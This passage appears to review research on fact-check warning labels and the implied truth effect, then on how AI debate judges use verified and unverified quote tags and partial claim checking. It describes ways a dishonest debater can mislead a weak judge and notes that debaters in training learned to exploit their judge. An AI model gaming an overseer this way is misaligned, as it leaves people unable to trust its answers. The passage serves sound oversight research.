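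The second experiment, in February 2019, used a far more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. In it, 1,568 people who had said they were willing to share political content online answered whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines on social media. They read instructions explaining that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined 75% of the headlines, and which ones would carry a stamp. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

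| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamp cut sharing of the false headlines that carried it almost in half, but raised sharing of unstamped false headlines by 6.4 percentage points. Across true and false headlines together, having no stamp in the middle group raised the odds of sharing by 26%, about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the last group (23%). Having no stamp seemed to increase sharing more for false headlines than for true ones (p = .038).

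When people saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said afterwards that they thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this to 16.0% and eliminated the implied truth effect on sharing. This is good evidence that the effect came from people assuming unstamped headlines had been verified.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize, because few social media users have any reason to think that fact-checkers have examined 75% of what they see. With that coverage and a checker that is wrong 10% of the time, belief in an untagged claim rises from 0.5 to 0.74 in the model, so the instructions gave participants a strong reason to trust headlines without a stamp.

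### How many false claims must carry a warning?

Warnings lower belief in the false claims they reach and raise it in the ones they miss. If the checker flags only a small share of false claims, the total effect could be harmful. Let $s$ be the share of false claims that carry a warning, $w$ the drop in belief in a claim that carries one, and $i$ the rise in belief in a claim that doesn't. Average belief in false claims then changes by $(1-s)i - sw$, which is zero when

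$$s = \frac{i}{i+w}$$

In the accuracy experiment, $i$ was 0.011 and $w$ was 0.032, so warnings had to reach about 26% of false headlines to break even. In the sharing experiment, $i$ was 6.4 points and $w$ was 13.7 points for false headlines, so the break-even share was about 32%. A checker that misses a tenth of the false claims it examines would need to examine about 29% of false headlines in the accuracy experiment and 35% in the sharing experiment.

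Pennycook and colleagues write that warnings do net harm if they reach fewer than one-third of false headlines. That is close to the threshold for sharing but a little high for accuracy. They also describe the implied truth effect as about one-third the size of the warning effect, which would put the threshold at one-quarter. The data are too imprecise to distinguish one-quarter from one-third. If the errors in the estimates of the two effects are independent, the threshold from the accuracy experiment could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%.

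These thresholds count only belief in false claims or sharing of them, which may reasonably matter most to a platform that wants to limit the spread of falsehoods. But a judge needs discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and the implied truth effect also raises belief in untagged true claims. In the accuracy experiment, it raised belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount, so it barely changed the gap between them. The warnings widened that gap by lowering belief in some false headlines. Correct warnings would therefore improve discernment, whatever share of false claims they covered.

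The sharing experiment is less favourable, because untagged false headlines gained more than true ones. By the same arithmetic, the gap between sharing of true and false headlines widens only if warnings reach about 14% of the false ones. (The paper gives the control group's figure for true headlines as both 40.9% and 40.1%, and the second would lower this threshold to 10%.)

All these calculations assume that $i$ and $w$ stay the same as coverage changes, which is unlikely. If readers notice that warnings are rare, they should infer little from a missing one. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the implied truth effect may be smaller when people think that most headlines go unchecked. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, $i/(i+w)$ is the probability the reader assigned to seeing a warning on that claim. A reader who expected a warning on 2% of posts would therefore have a break-even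 point of 2%.

This suggests that the main danger is readers overestimating coverage. Suppose again that readers think the checker examines half of all claims, but it examines only a tenth. Then 9 of every 100 false claims carry a warning, and readers' belief in those falls to 0.10, while their belief in the other 91 rises to 0.63. Average belief in false claims rises from 0.50 to about 0.59. If the checker had examined half of all claims, as readers thought, it would have fallen to 0.39. A platform could reduce this danger by telling readers how much it checks.

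Readers may also overestimate how accurate the checker is. In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found that participants relied on misplaced warnings when deciding which news to trust. The paper attributes this to experience, since most warnings people see come from humans and are correct. Overestimating accuracy would lead readers to trust untagged claims too much, because a missing warning is stronger evidence that a claim is true when the checker rarely makes mistakes. With 50% coverage, belief in an untagged claim should rise to 0.63 if the checker is wrong 10% of the time, but only to 0.57 if it is wrong 30% of the time. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites evidence that warnings on true claims also reduce trust in accurate content, and concludes that coverage and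 accuracy both matter.

Even a well-staffed checker leaves some gaps in coverage. According to an email leaked in 2017, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story "Disputed" after fact-checkers had disputed it, so a false story could spread untagged during its most influential period. Fact-checkers also usually reserve warnings for blatant fabrications. Pennycook and colleagues worry that these warnings make subtler material, such as a slanted account of a real event, look better by comparison.

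### Later tests

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "robustly observe" the effect. Other teams have found more mixed results, though most of the recent work is about labels that mark images as AI-generated rather than labels that mark claims as false.

The closest test with fact-checkers' tags is by Clayton and colleagues, who left two of their six false headlines untagged. On their scale of 1 to 4, ratings of untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 when other headlines carried "Disputed" tags and by 0.04 when they carried "Rated false" tags. Neither rise was statistically significant, and ratings of untagged true headlines didn't change measurably either. These estimates are close to the effect in the accuracy experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which equals about 0.03 points on the same scale, so the result isn't a failed replication. Clayton and colleagues say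 their study wasn't precise enough to detect an effect that small.

Their results differ more on the warnings, which lowered ratings by 0.24 and 0.34 points. If their estimates for untagged headlines are right, warnings need to reach only about 8% to 11% of false headlines to break even. At the upper end of their margin of error for "Rated false", this would rise to about 32%. The study therefore can't rule out Pennycook and colleagues' threshold, but it shows that a more effective warning can lower the threshold a lot.

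The meta-analysis by Martel and Rand can't show what happens at low coverage, because its treatment groups saw warnings on most false posts.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for a similar effect with images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with pictures made or altered with AI. In two groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the events in each picture had really happened. Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by about a fifth as much. That ratio gives a break-even point of 17%. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so it can't measure such a small spillover precisely.

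Two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, point the same way. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that people found unlabelled content more authentic when other posts carried AI labels. *It Works When It Works* found only "limited evidence" that labelling some political images made people more likely to think later, unlabelled images were human-made. Its labels told people where an image came from but did not affect whether they thought it was true.

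*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when readers treat an AI label as a sign that a claim is false. In the survey, 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts. The posts paired true and false claims with real photographs and AI-generated images in equal numbers, so readers could not tell from an image's origin whether the claim was true. A control group saw no labels, one group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and another saw some labels in the wrong places.

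People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated with AI images when the images were labeled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But people who saw labels were also more likely to disbelieve true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with their average score on a standard measure falling from 0.47 to 0.41 (p = .046).

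Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the platform to label all false content, which would be an implied truth effect caused by misunderstanding the label. Alternatively, the labels may have drawn attention to AI images and away from older tricks, such as real photographs used out of context. Belief in true claims with real photographs didn't rise measurably, which counts a little against the first explanation, since readers who trusted unlabelled posts more should have trusted the true ones more too.

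Either way, the loss of discernment here differs from the result of the accuracy experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, where every warning was informative about whether a claim was true. A flag about a claim's origin or wording can lead readers to doubt true claims or believe false ones if they take it as a judgment of whether the claim is true. Verified tags in AI debates carry the same risk.

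Knowing that labelling is incomplete may not be enough to prevent the problem. In the group with correct labels, 67.3% of participants said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The question may have suggested the answer, but these participants evidently didn't think the labelling was perfect.

The implied truth effect is probably real but usually small. The best evidence is the sharing experiment, which also tested the explanation but used unusually strong conditions. An opposing effect may also make the implied truth effect hard to detect. A reader who sees many warnings learns that the feed contains many falsehoods and may start to doubt everything in it. In the example with 50% coverage, if the warnings lower the reader's initial belief from 0.5 to 0.4, belief in an untagged claim ends up at 0.54 instead of 0.63.

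### Should a checker tag true claims too?

The sharing experiment gives the strongest argument for doing so. Counting stamped and unstamped headlines together, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines without stamps, 21.1% with "FALSE" stamps alone, and 17.0% with both "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps. For true headlines, the figures were 40.9%, 44.5% and 43.3%. The gap between true and false headlines therefore grew from 11 points without stamps to 23 with "FALSE" stamps alone and 26 with both, so most of the benefit came from the "FALSE" stamps.

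They also had a drawback that the model doesn't predict. With both stamps in use, people were less willing to share unstamped headlines than the control group was, whether the headlines were true or false (p = .003). Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that sharing depends on more than perceived accuracy. For example, someone may worry about looking careless if they share an unconfirmed story when they could share a confirmed one. Readers may also suspect that the checker tried and failed to confirm an unstamped headline.

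This drawback would matter more if a smaller share of true claims were tagged. In the experiment, "TRUE" stamps reached three-quarters of the true headlines, so it affected relatively few of them. If a checker could confirm only 5% of true claims, readers might become warier of the other 95%. Tagging true claims therefore reduces the risk that people trust untagged falsehoods too much but raises the risk that they trust untagged truths too little. That is worthwhile if readers are otherwise too trusting, but participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues already tended to reject true claims more readily than they accepted false ones.

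Höltervennhoff and colleagues nevertheless recommend certifying authentic content as well as labelling AI images, partly because of this general scepticism. YouTube already does so for some videos, adding the note "Captured with a camera" when a digitally signed record shows that the video is authentic. Such a record takes much less work to check than a news story, so it avoids the main practical objection to "TRUE" tags, which is that fact-checkers would have to spend time confirming claims that few people doubt.

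## Do judges in AI debates heed verified and unverified tags?

Debates between language models usually tag quotes as verified or unverified, but the earlier human debates marked only verified quotes. Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, take turns as debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science fiction story that the judge couldn't see. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The interface highlighted the quotes in yellow to show that they were verbatim.

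Judges did better in these debates than in consultancies (84% against 74%, p = .04), but certified quotes can't explain the difference, because both formats had them. Consultants even showed their judges more of the story, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5% in debates. Those who argued for the wrong answer still fooled their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent also makes a debater's own claims more credible, because the judge can see whether the opponent refutes them.

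When GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 provided less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people, and verifying a quote is little help to a judge who has already seen it.

### How a quote gets its tag

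Debates between models need an automatic checker because models sometimes make up quotes. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Radhakrishnan, describes a system in which the debater puts markers around each quote. A program checks whether the quote matches the text, then replaces the markers with a v_quote (verified) or u_quote (unverified) tag. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Khan and colleagues adapted this system in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

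In Radhakrishnan's version, each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, so only the judge could react to the tags. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds, and the debaters saw the tags from earlier rounds before writing their next argument. The debaters' instructions said the judge would deduct points for unverified quotes. A tag could therefore influence the verdict directly, or indirectly by giving the opponent something to attack.

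Both versions give a harmless copying error the same tag as a fabrication. Even a quote shortened with an ellipsis would fail the check in the program used by Khan and colleagues, because the program would remove the dots and then search for the remaining words as one continuous passage. Khan and colleagues did separate inventions from near misses when they later analysed the debaters' quotes. They counted a quote as fake if it was more than seven words long and had no sequence of words in common with the story. The judge never received this information, although a third tag for near misses would have been easy to add.

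This matters because a failed match can be weak evidence about which side is right. Suppose the debater with the correct answer miscopies 10% of quotes, and the debater with the wrong answer miscopies or invents 15%. A judge who starts at even odds and sees one unverified tag should then give the debater who received it a probability of

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.15} = 0.40$$

The judge should also give less weight to whatever the quote seemed to prove, but has little reason to reject the debater's whole case. People may go further. Michael and colleagues found that their judges usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. In 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had said something false and been exposed. A judge who takes every unverified tag as a sign of lying would wrongly rule against honest debaters more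 often.

### Debates with and without quotes

In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. The model judges' gain closed about three-fifths of the gap to the 92.5% accuracy of a model that could read the whole story. All these debates used tags, so the figures include any effect the tags had but don't measure it separately.

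Khan and colleagues came closer to measuring whether judges heed the tags by removing parts of the debate. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, they compared arguments without quotes, quotes without arguments, and the usual mix of both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotes alone. The order was the same in consultancy.

The poor result for arguments alone doesn't show that the tags work. Removing the quotes removes passages from the story along with their tags, so even a judge who ignored the tags would lose the passages. To isolate the effect of the tags, researchers would need to show judges the same quotes with different tags.

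The comparison is more informative about the debaters' prose. Adding arguments to the quotes made the judge less accurate, because free text helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the debater with the right one. The tags don't prevent this because they cover only quotes.

Khan and colleagues also found that in a tournament between 20 versions of four language models, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotes. The researchers think this is probably one reason why GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. But a model that copies text more accurately is also likely to argue better, which could have helped GPT-4-Turbo win too.

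A comparison within the same model avoids this problem. Some debaters wrote up to 32 versions of each argument. The program tagged the quotes, and a second model, with much the same instructions as the judge, picked the most persuasive version. The same models had more verified quotes in their arguments with this selection than without it. The selecting model must therefore have tended to pick versions with more verified quotes, which is what we would expect if it heeded the tags. But it might have picked many of them even without the tags, because a real passage from the story may be more specific and convincing than an invented one.

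### The same quotes with different tags

In one experiment, Khan and colleagues changed the tags in finished debates on 150 questions but left the text alone. They either removed the tags or changed one side's verified tags to unverified. They ran the experiment while working on the judge's instructions and report it in an appendix.

With the first set of instructions, these changes made no real difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones. Khan and colleagues write that, without careful instructions, language models tend to accept whatever they are told.

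They then explained the tags more explicitly and added advice on how to reason about them. In their published instructions, they told the judge not to trust unverified quotes, to treat quotes in ordinary quotation marks as unverified, and to consider whether it could trust each debater based on the verified quotes. They repeated the warning just before the judge answered. With these stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were tagged unverified and low when the right side's were.

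This is the best evidence that a judge in an AI debate can heed the tags. General suspicion can't explain the result, because accuracy moved in opposite directions depending on which side had the unverified tags. But the tags had little effect by themselves, unlike the "Rated false" labels on headlines, which lowered belief without any instruction to distrust the labelled posts.

However, the experiment was a fairly easy test. It changed the tags on all of one side's quotes, so the judge had to choose between a debater with verified evidence and one with none. In most debates, the difference would be one or two failed quotes. A judge that simply counted verified quotes would also pass the test, and a debater could win by giving that judge many genuine but irrelevant quotes. Khan and colleagues also changed the explanation and the reasoning advice together, so we can't tell which one made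 the judge respond to the tags.

The result also doesn't show how much of a flagged quote's influence remained. Calculating that share requires the same debate without the quote. The debates without quotes don't provide this comparison, because the debaters wrote different arguments for them. Removing the tags doesn't provide a neutral comparison either, because the published instructions tell the judge to distrust untagged quotes. With 150 questions, an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small remaining influence would be hard to detect.

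The experiment may understate the effect of tags in one respect. The debaters had finished writing before the researchers changed anything, so nobody pointed out that the other side's quotes had failed verification. In a live debate, the opponent would see the tags and could draw the judge's attention to them.

The altered tags were also wrong, since the quotes they marked as unverified were in the story. The judge lost accuracy by trusting a checker it had no reason to doubt, and the same could happen in the debate about Dan and the time machine.

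Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes after being told not to, much as jurors sometimes use evidence that a court has excluded. Khan and colleagues list this as one of four biases they saw in the judges. They don't report how often this happened, but it was one of their reasons for rewriting the instructions.

A judge can also be trained instead of instructed. Radhakrishnan trained a judge on the correct answers while the debaters were also learning. On 500 questions kept out of the training, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the question and answers stayed at about 67%. A judge trained this way could learn how often an unverified tag marks a harmless error and how much weight to give it. But Radhakrishnan didn't vary the tags, so the improvement could have come entirely from judging arguments better.

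### What human judges did with the tags

The evidence on people is less direct, because nobody swapped the tags human judges saw. Khan and colleagues highlighted verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow (the colour Michael and colleagues had used for certified quotes). Most judges who answered the survey said they relied mainly on quotes, so they probably noticed the colours, but this doesn't show how they used them.

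The judges' mistakes are a better clue. In the final test, 161 of their 953 verdicts were wrong. Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's explanation for each wrong verdict and listed what had contributed to it. Unverified quotes from the honest side contributed to 3% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies and none of those in debates. So the strict text match rarely, if ever, made an honest debater lose. The debater, GPT-4-Turbo, seldom misquoted the story, and a model that misquoted more often might have had more trouble.

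Most of the mistakes involved problems that a text match can't detect. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes. In 26%, quotes could hardly have demonstrated the right answer, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. We can't learn from an analysis of mistakes how often an unverified tag stopped a fabricated quote from misleading a judge, because those verdicts were correct.

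### Judges who already have an opinion

The tag-swapping experiment dates from the winter of 2023–24, and its models are now several generations old. Later studies have mostly compared debate with other protocols rather than comparing different tags. These studies are still relevant to flags, because a judge who isn't open to evidence won't gain much from knowing which evidence is genuine.

Prior opinions are a common obstacle, but few people have any about the events in a science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones. The judges rated specific claims as true or false before and after a debate or consultancy in which GPT-4o argued from reference sources.

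Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics equally, by about 7 points, but consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by about 7 points and raised that of sceptics by 5. As a result, debate had a larger advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges, which Rahman and colleagues emphasise. Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics (a difference that could be due to chance).

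When a single consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49% of the time. The consultants in this study had real sources to cite, so a checker that confirmed only that a source existed might not have helped much.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a larger gain for people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same (51% before and 49% after).

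Some judges answered a related question after the debate instead of the one debated. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, they might answer a question about a crash in 2000. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data provide no real support for the paper's claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. A judge who changes their mind about one claim may still keep other conclusions that depended on the same mistake, as readers did after corrections of a fraud accusation.

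The paper tested eight models as judges and found no comparable gain in most conditions. But simulated opinions can sometimes help. Rahman and colleagues had model judges imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona.

### Judges who can check for themselves

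In the story debates, judges depend on tags because they can't see the text. Debate seems to help most when the judge lacks information in this way. Khan and colleagues found that when debaters and judge had the same information, debate usually made GPT-4 less accurate than answering alone. Two studies from 2026 examine debate with shared information, using code and logic puzzles where the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

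The first study, by Elasky and Nakasako, has mostly negative results. They paired small debaters with smaller judges, such as GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano. The debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong, and the judge could reject both. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed answers, with no arguments, did as well or better in nearly every condition.

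Judges erred mainly by accepting wrong answers. In one set of coding tasks, GPT-5-nano accepted 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both debaters were wrong, it gave the right verdict only 11% of the time after debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters who answer each other's objections create the impression that one of them must be right. In the story debates one debater always was right, because the researchers assigned one of them the correct answer.

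A few months later, the same researchers and a colleague got better results with a different format and mostly stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. In the baseline, consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge couldn't do well by accepting every answer.

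They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the claims in front of it or merely summarised them. The table combines the two results, with the checking rates from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked claims in consultancy | Judge checked claims in debate |
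|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | -0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the three judges that kept checking. The other two checked less once a critic was present, and debate made no significant difference to their scores. In these two pairs the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the study, with only five pairs in total, can't separate the effect of the judge checking less from that of an unhelpful critic.

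Two examples show how judges checked a critic's objections. In one, a program was supposed to build a tree with a given total size, but the limit it used to detect impossible requests was too low. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct limit and gave a case that would fail. The judge then worked out the limit again, traced a small example through the code and changed its verdict. In the other example, a critic correctly noted that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the program didn't contain, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

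The second judge saw the correction and even appeared to check it, which is a reason not to trust a judge's own account of how it used a flag. A flag would also give a judge less information than these critics did, because it states only a result, with no counterexample to test. In the three successful pairs, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single objection can evidently be enough if it contains something the judge can check.

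Elasky and colleagues also found that telling the judge to be sceptical can do harm. Their original prompt did this, and the judge rejected many more correct answers without catching many more wrong ones. With a simpler prompt, the gain from debate for the Qwen3.5-122B pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, partly because the sceptical prompt had lowered the score for consultancy. Khan and colleagues used strict instructions but avoided this problem in their tag-swapping test, probably because the instructions specified exactly which quotes to distrust.

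Training puts more pressure on the judge than any of these tests do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics. The debaters also learned to exploit the judge. If the judge rewards verified tags, debaters in training have an incentive to collect as many as they can, whether or not the quotes help answer the question.

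## Can checking only some claims mislead a judge?

A program can easily match every quote in a debate against a story. Checking whether a statement is true takes more work, so a judge may have time to check only a few statements. In a 2026 experiment on limited verification, model judges made more mistakes when they could check a claim or two than when they could check none. A judge who followed Bayes' rule would do at least as well on average with a few checks as with none, since the judge could ignore an unhelpful one.

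The author had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, then produced 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer was that the blockade strengthened it, because the Compact learned to smelt iron and the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The argument for the wrong answer was that the Compact lost its supply of tin and paid heavily for an inferior substitute, while the Confederacy still controlled the mountain passes.

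Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The debaters could read the description of the continent but the judge couldn't. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It could ask a checker, another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a claim from the debate, and the checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Each judge read every debate four times, with a limit of 0, 1, 2 or 5 checks. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

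| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | – |

The large judge got 6 of the 318 debates wrong with no checks, 28 with one check, and 30 with two.

### How strong was the original evidence?

If we treat the debates as independent, chance would almost never produce the large judge's rises at one and two checks (p is about .0001 or lower). The smaller rise at five checks is less certain (p = .02). For the small judge, only the rise at two checks is significant (p = .02), and it would not be after a standard correction for testing three numbers of checks.

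The debates weren't independent, though. A question that misleads the judge once will probably mislead it again, so three debates on one question provide less evidence than debates on three questions. In the worst case, all three would end the same way, leaving only 106 independent results. The large judge's rises at one and two checks would still have p-values of about .02, but the small judge's would be well within the range of chance. But each judge read the same transcripts at every number of checks, which usually makes a comparison more precise. A test that used this pairing would require the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and the original write-up gives only totals.

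The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence that enough checking solves the problem. A judge with a true error rate of 7% would have about a 6% chance of getting 39 debates right in a row. At the 5.3% error rate seen with five checks, the chance would be about 12%.

### Two explanations and two bugs

The author read the debates that a judge decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main patterns. In about 60% of the large judge's cases, the checker rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. In about 80% of the small judge's cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then treated the confirmation as support for that debater's answer.

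In one question, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the Directorate had paid but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The judge received the answer "no", which made the honest debater's claim look false even though its main point, the payment, was true.

The correct reply was "not addressed", and the checker may have given it. Jack Maiorino, who continued the project with the original author, found that the code had recorded every "not addressed" reply as "no". Nearly all the judge's questions were also garbled when they reached the checker. The two researchers retracted their conclusions about why checking had hurt the judge. The recording bug would produce exactly the result in the penalty example, so that result may come from the bug rather than from anything about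 debate.

### The follow-up experiments

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a corrected checker. The table shows how much a few checks increased the judges' error rate, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Checks | Rise in errors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debates, with the bugs | A few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Original debates, bugs fixed | A few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
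| New debates about the same continents | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| The same new debates, judged by Qwen3.8 and Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New fictional worlds, mostly recent frontier models | 1 | 0.77 | 0.43 to 1.10 |

The bugs therefore explain about half of the original effect. Part of the rest seems to come from the conversation around the checks. Extra turns with no information raised the error rate by 1.6 points, and much of the harm disappeared when the researchers put the same questions and replies into a neutral table and showed it to the judge in a fresh conversation. A judge that has used its only question on a claim may overestimate that claim's importance, although the experiments didn't isolate this explanation. After the researchers fixed the bugs, the large judge no longer appeared to recover with more checks.

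The new debates were also flawed, because the correct answer stayed in the same position whenever a judge reread a debate, so a judge's preference for one position could have distorted the result. Adjusting for this gave a rise of 4.6 points instead of 3.9. In a comment on the project's page, *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, Satoshi Kawasaki pointed out that the adjusted figure averages a rise of 1.4 points for one position and 7.7 for the other. The average is probably above zero, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers arranged the answers.

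In the last experiment, strong judges made too few mistakes without checks for a rise to be visible, so the researchers gave the dishonest side a stronger model (Claude Fable 5.1) than the honest side (Claude Sonnet 5.5). Seven judges then read debates on 1,070 questions. They were wrong 4.34% of the time without checks and 5.11% with one check, a difference of about 58 mistakes in 7,490 verdicts. Six of the seven judges did worse with one check. With two checks the rise was 0.21 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and with six checks there was no rise.

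Even the small rise with one check is uncertain. A filter was meant to block questions that simply asked for the answer, but about one in ten of the questions it allowed broke or may have broken that rule. Maiorino reports that the effect would disappear if such questions had changed the verdict in about 0.25% of sessions, and calls the result suggestive.

A few checks can probably hurt a weak judge, but there is little reason to expect them to hurt a strong one much. The weakest judge in the last experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, was wrong 21% of the time without checks, while no other judge was wrong more than 2.9% of the time. Judges that could read the full description of the world were wrong 0.59% of the time without the debate and 2.41% with it. Khan and colleagues earlier saw a similar pattern with GPT-4.

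### Choosing which claim to check

The retraction removed the evidence that irrelevant confirmations had caused the mistakes, but they could still mislead a judge. Bayes' rule shows how much a confirmation should count. If $H$ is the honest debater's answer and $D$ the dishonest debater's, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{reply})}{P(D \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid H)}{P(\text{reply} \mid D)}$$

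Suppose the Confederacy would have kept the mountain passes whether or not the blockade strengthened the Compact. A confirmation that it kept them is equally likely under both answers, so the last ratio is 1 and the judge's odds shouldn't change. A judge who starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the honest answer, a probability of 0.80, should stay there. If the judge instead treats the confirmation as three times as likely under the dishonest answer, the probability of the honest answer falls to 0.57. A second confirmation of the same kind lowers it to 0.31 and changes the verdict, although the checker has made no mistakes.

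A dishonest debater could exploit partial checking by filling an argument with true statements that don't settle the question. Most of the checked claims would then turn out to be true. The judge might also give more credit to the debater's unchecked claims, much as readers do in the implied truth effect.

In theory, very few checks can be enough if a debater helps choose them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right answer. In its main procedure, one debater works through a computation step by step, the opponent picks a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent has a reason to pick the step that matters most, because a false accusation would lose the debate.

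In the fictional-world experiments, the judge chose which claims to check. Their questions also differed from a computation, in which one wrong step can invalidate the answer. If the Confederacy kept its passes but lost its tolls, the judge would still have to decide which mattered more. The theory therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments, but it suggests testing a variation in which each debater names the opposing claim that the judge should check.

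### Genuine quotes that don't support the claim

A checker could also check whether a quote supports the statement attached to it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often quotes fail to do so when nobody is trying to mislead. They gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines, asked them 222 medical questions, and told them to back every claim with a word-for-word quote. A program checked whether the quotes were genuine, and a language model judged whether they fully supported the claims.

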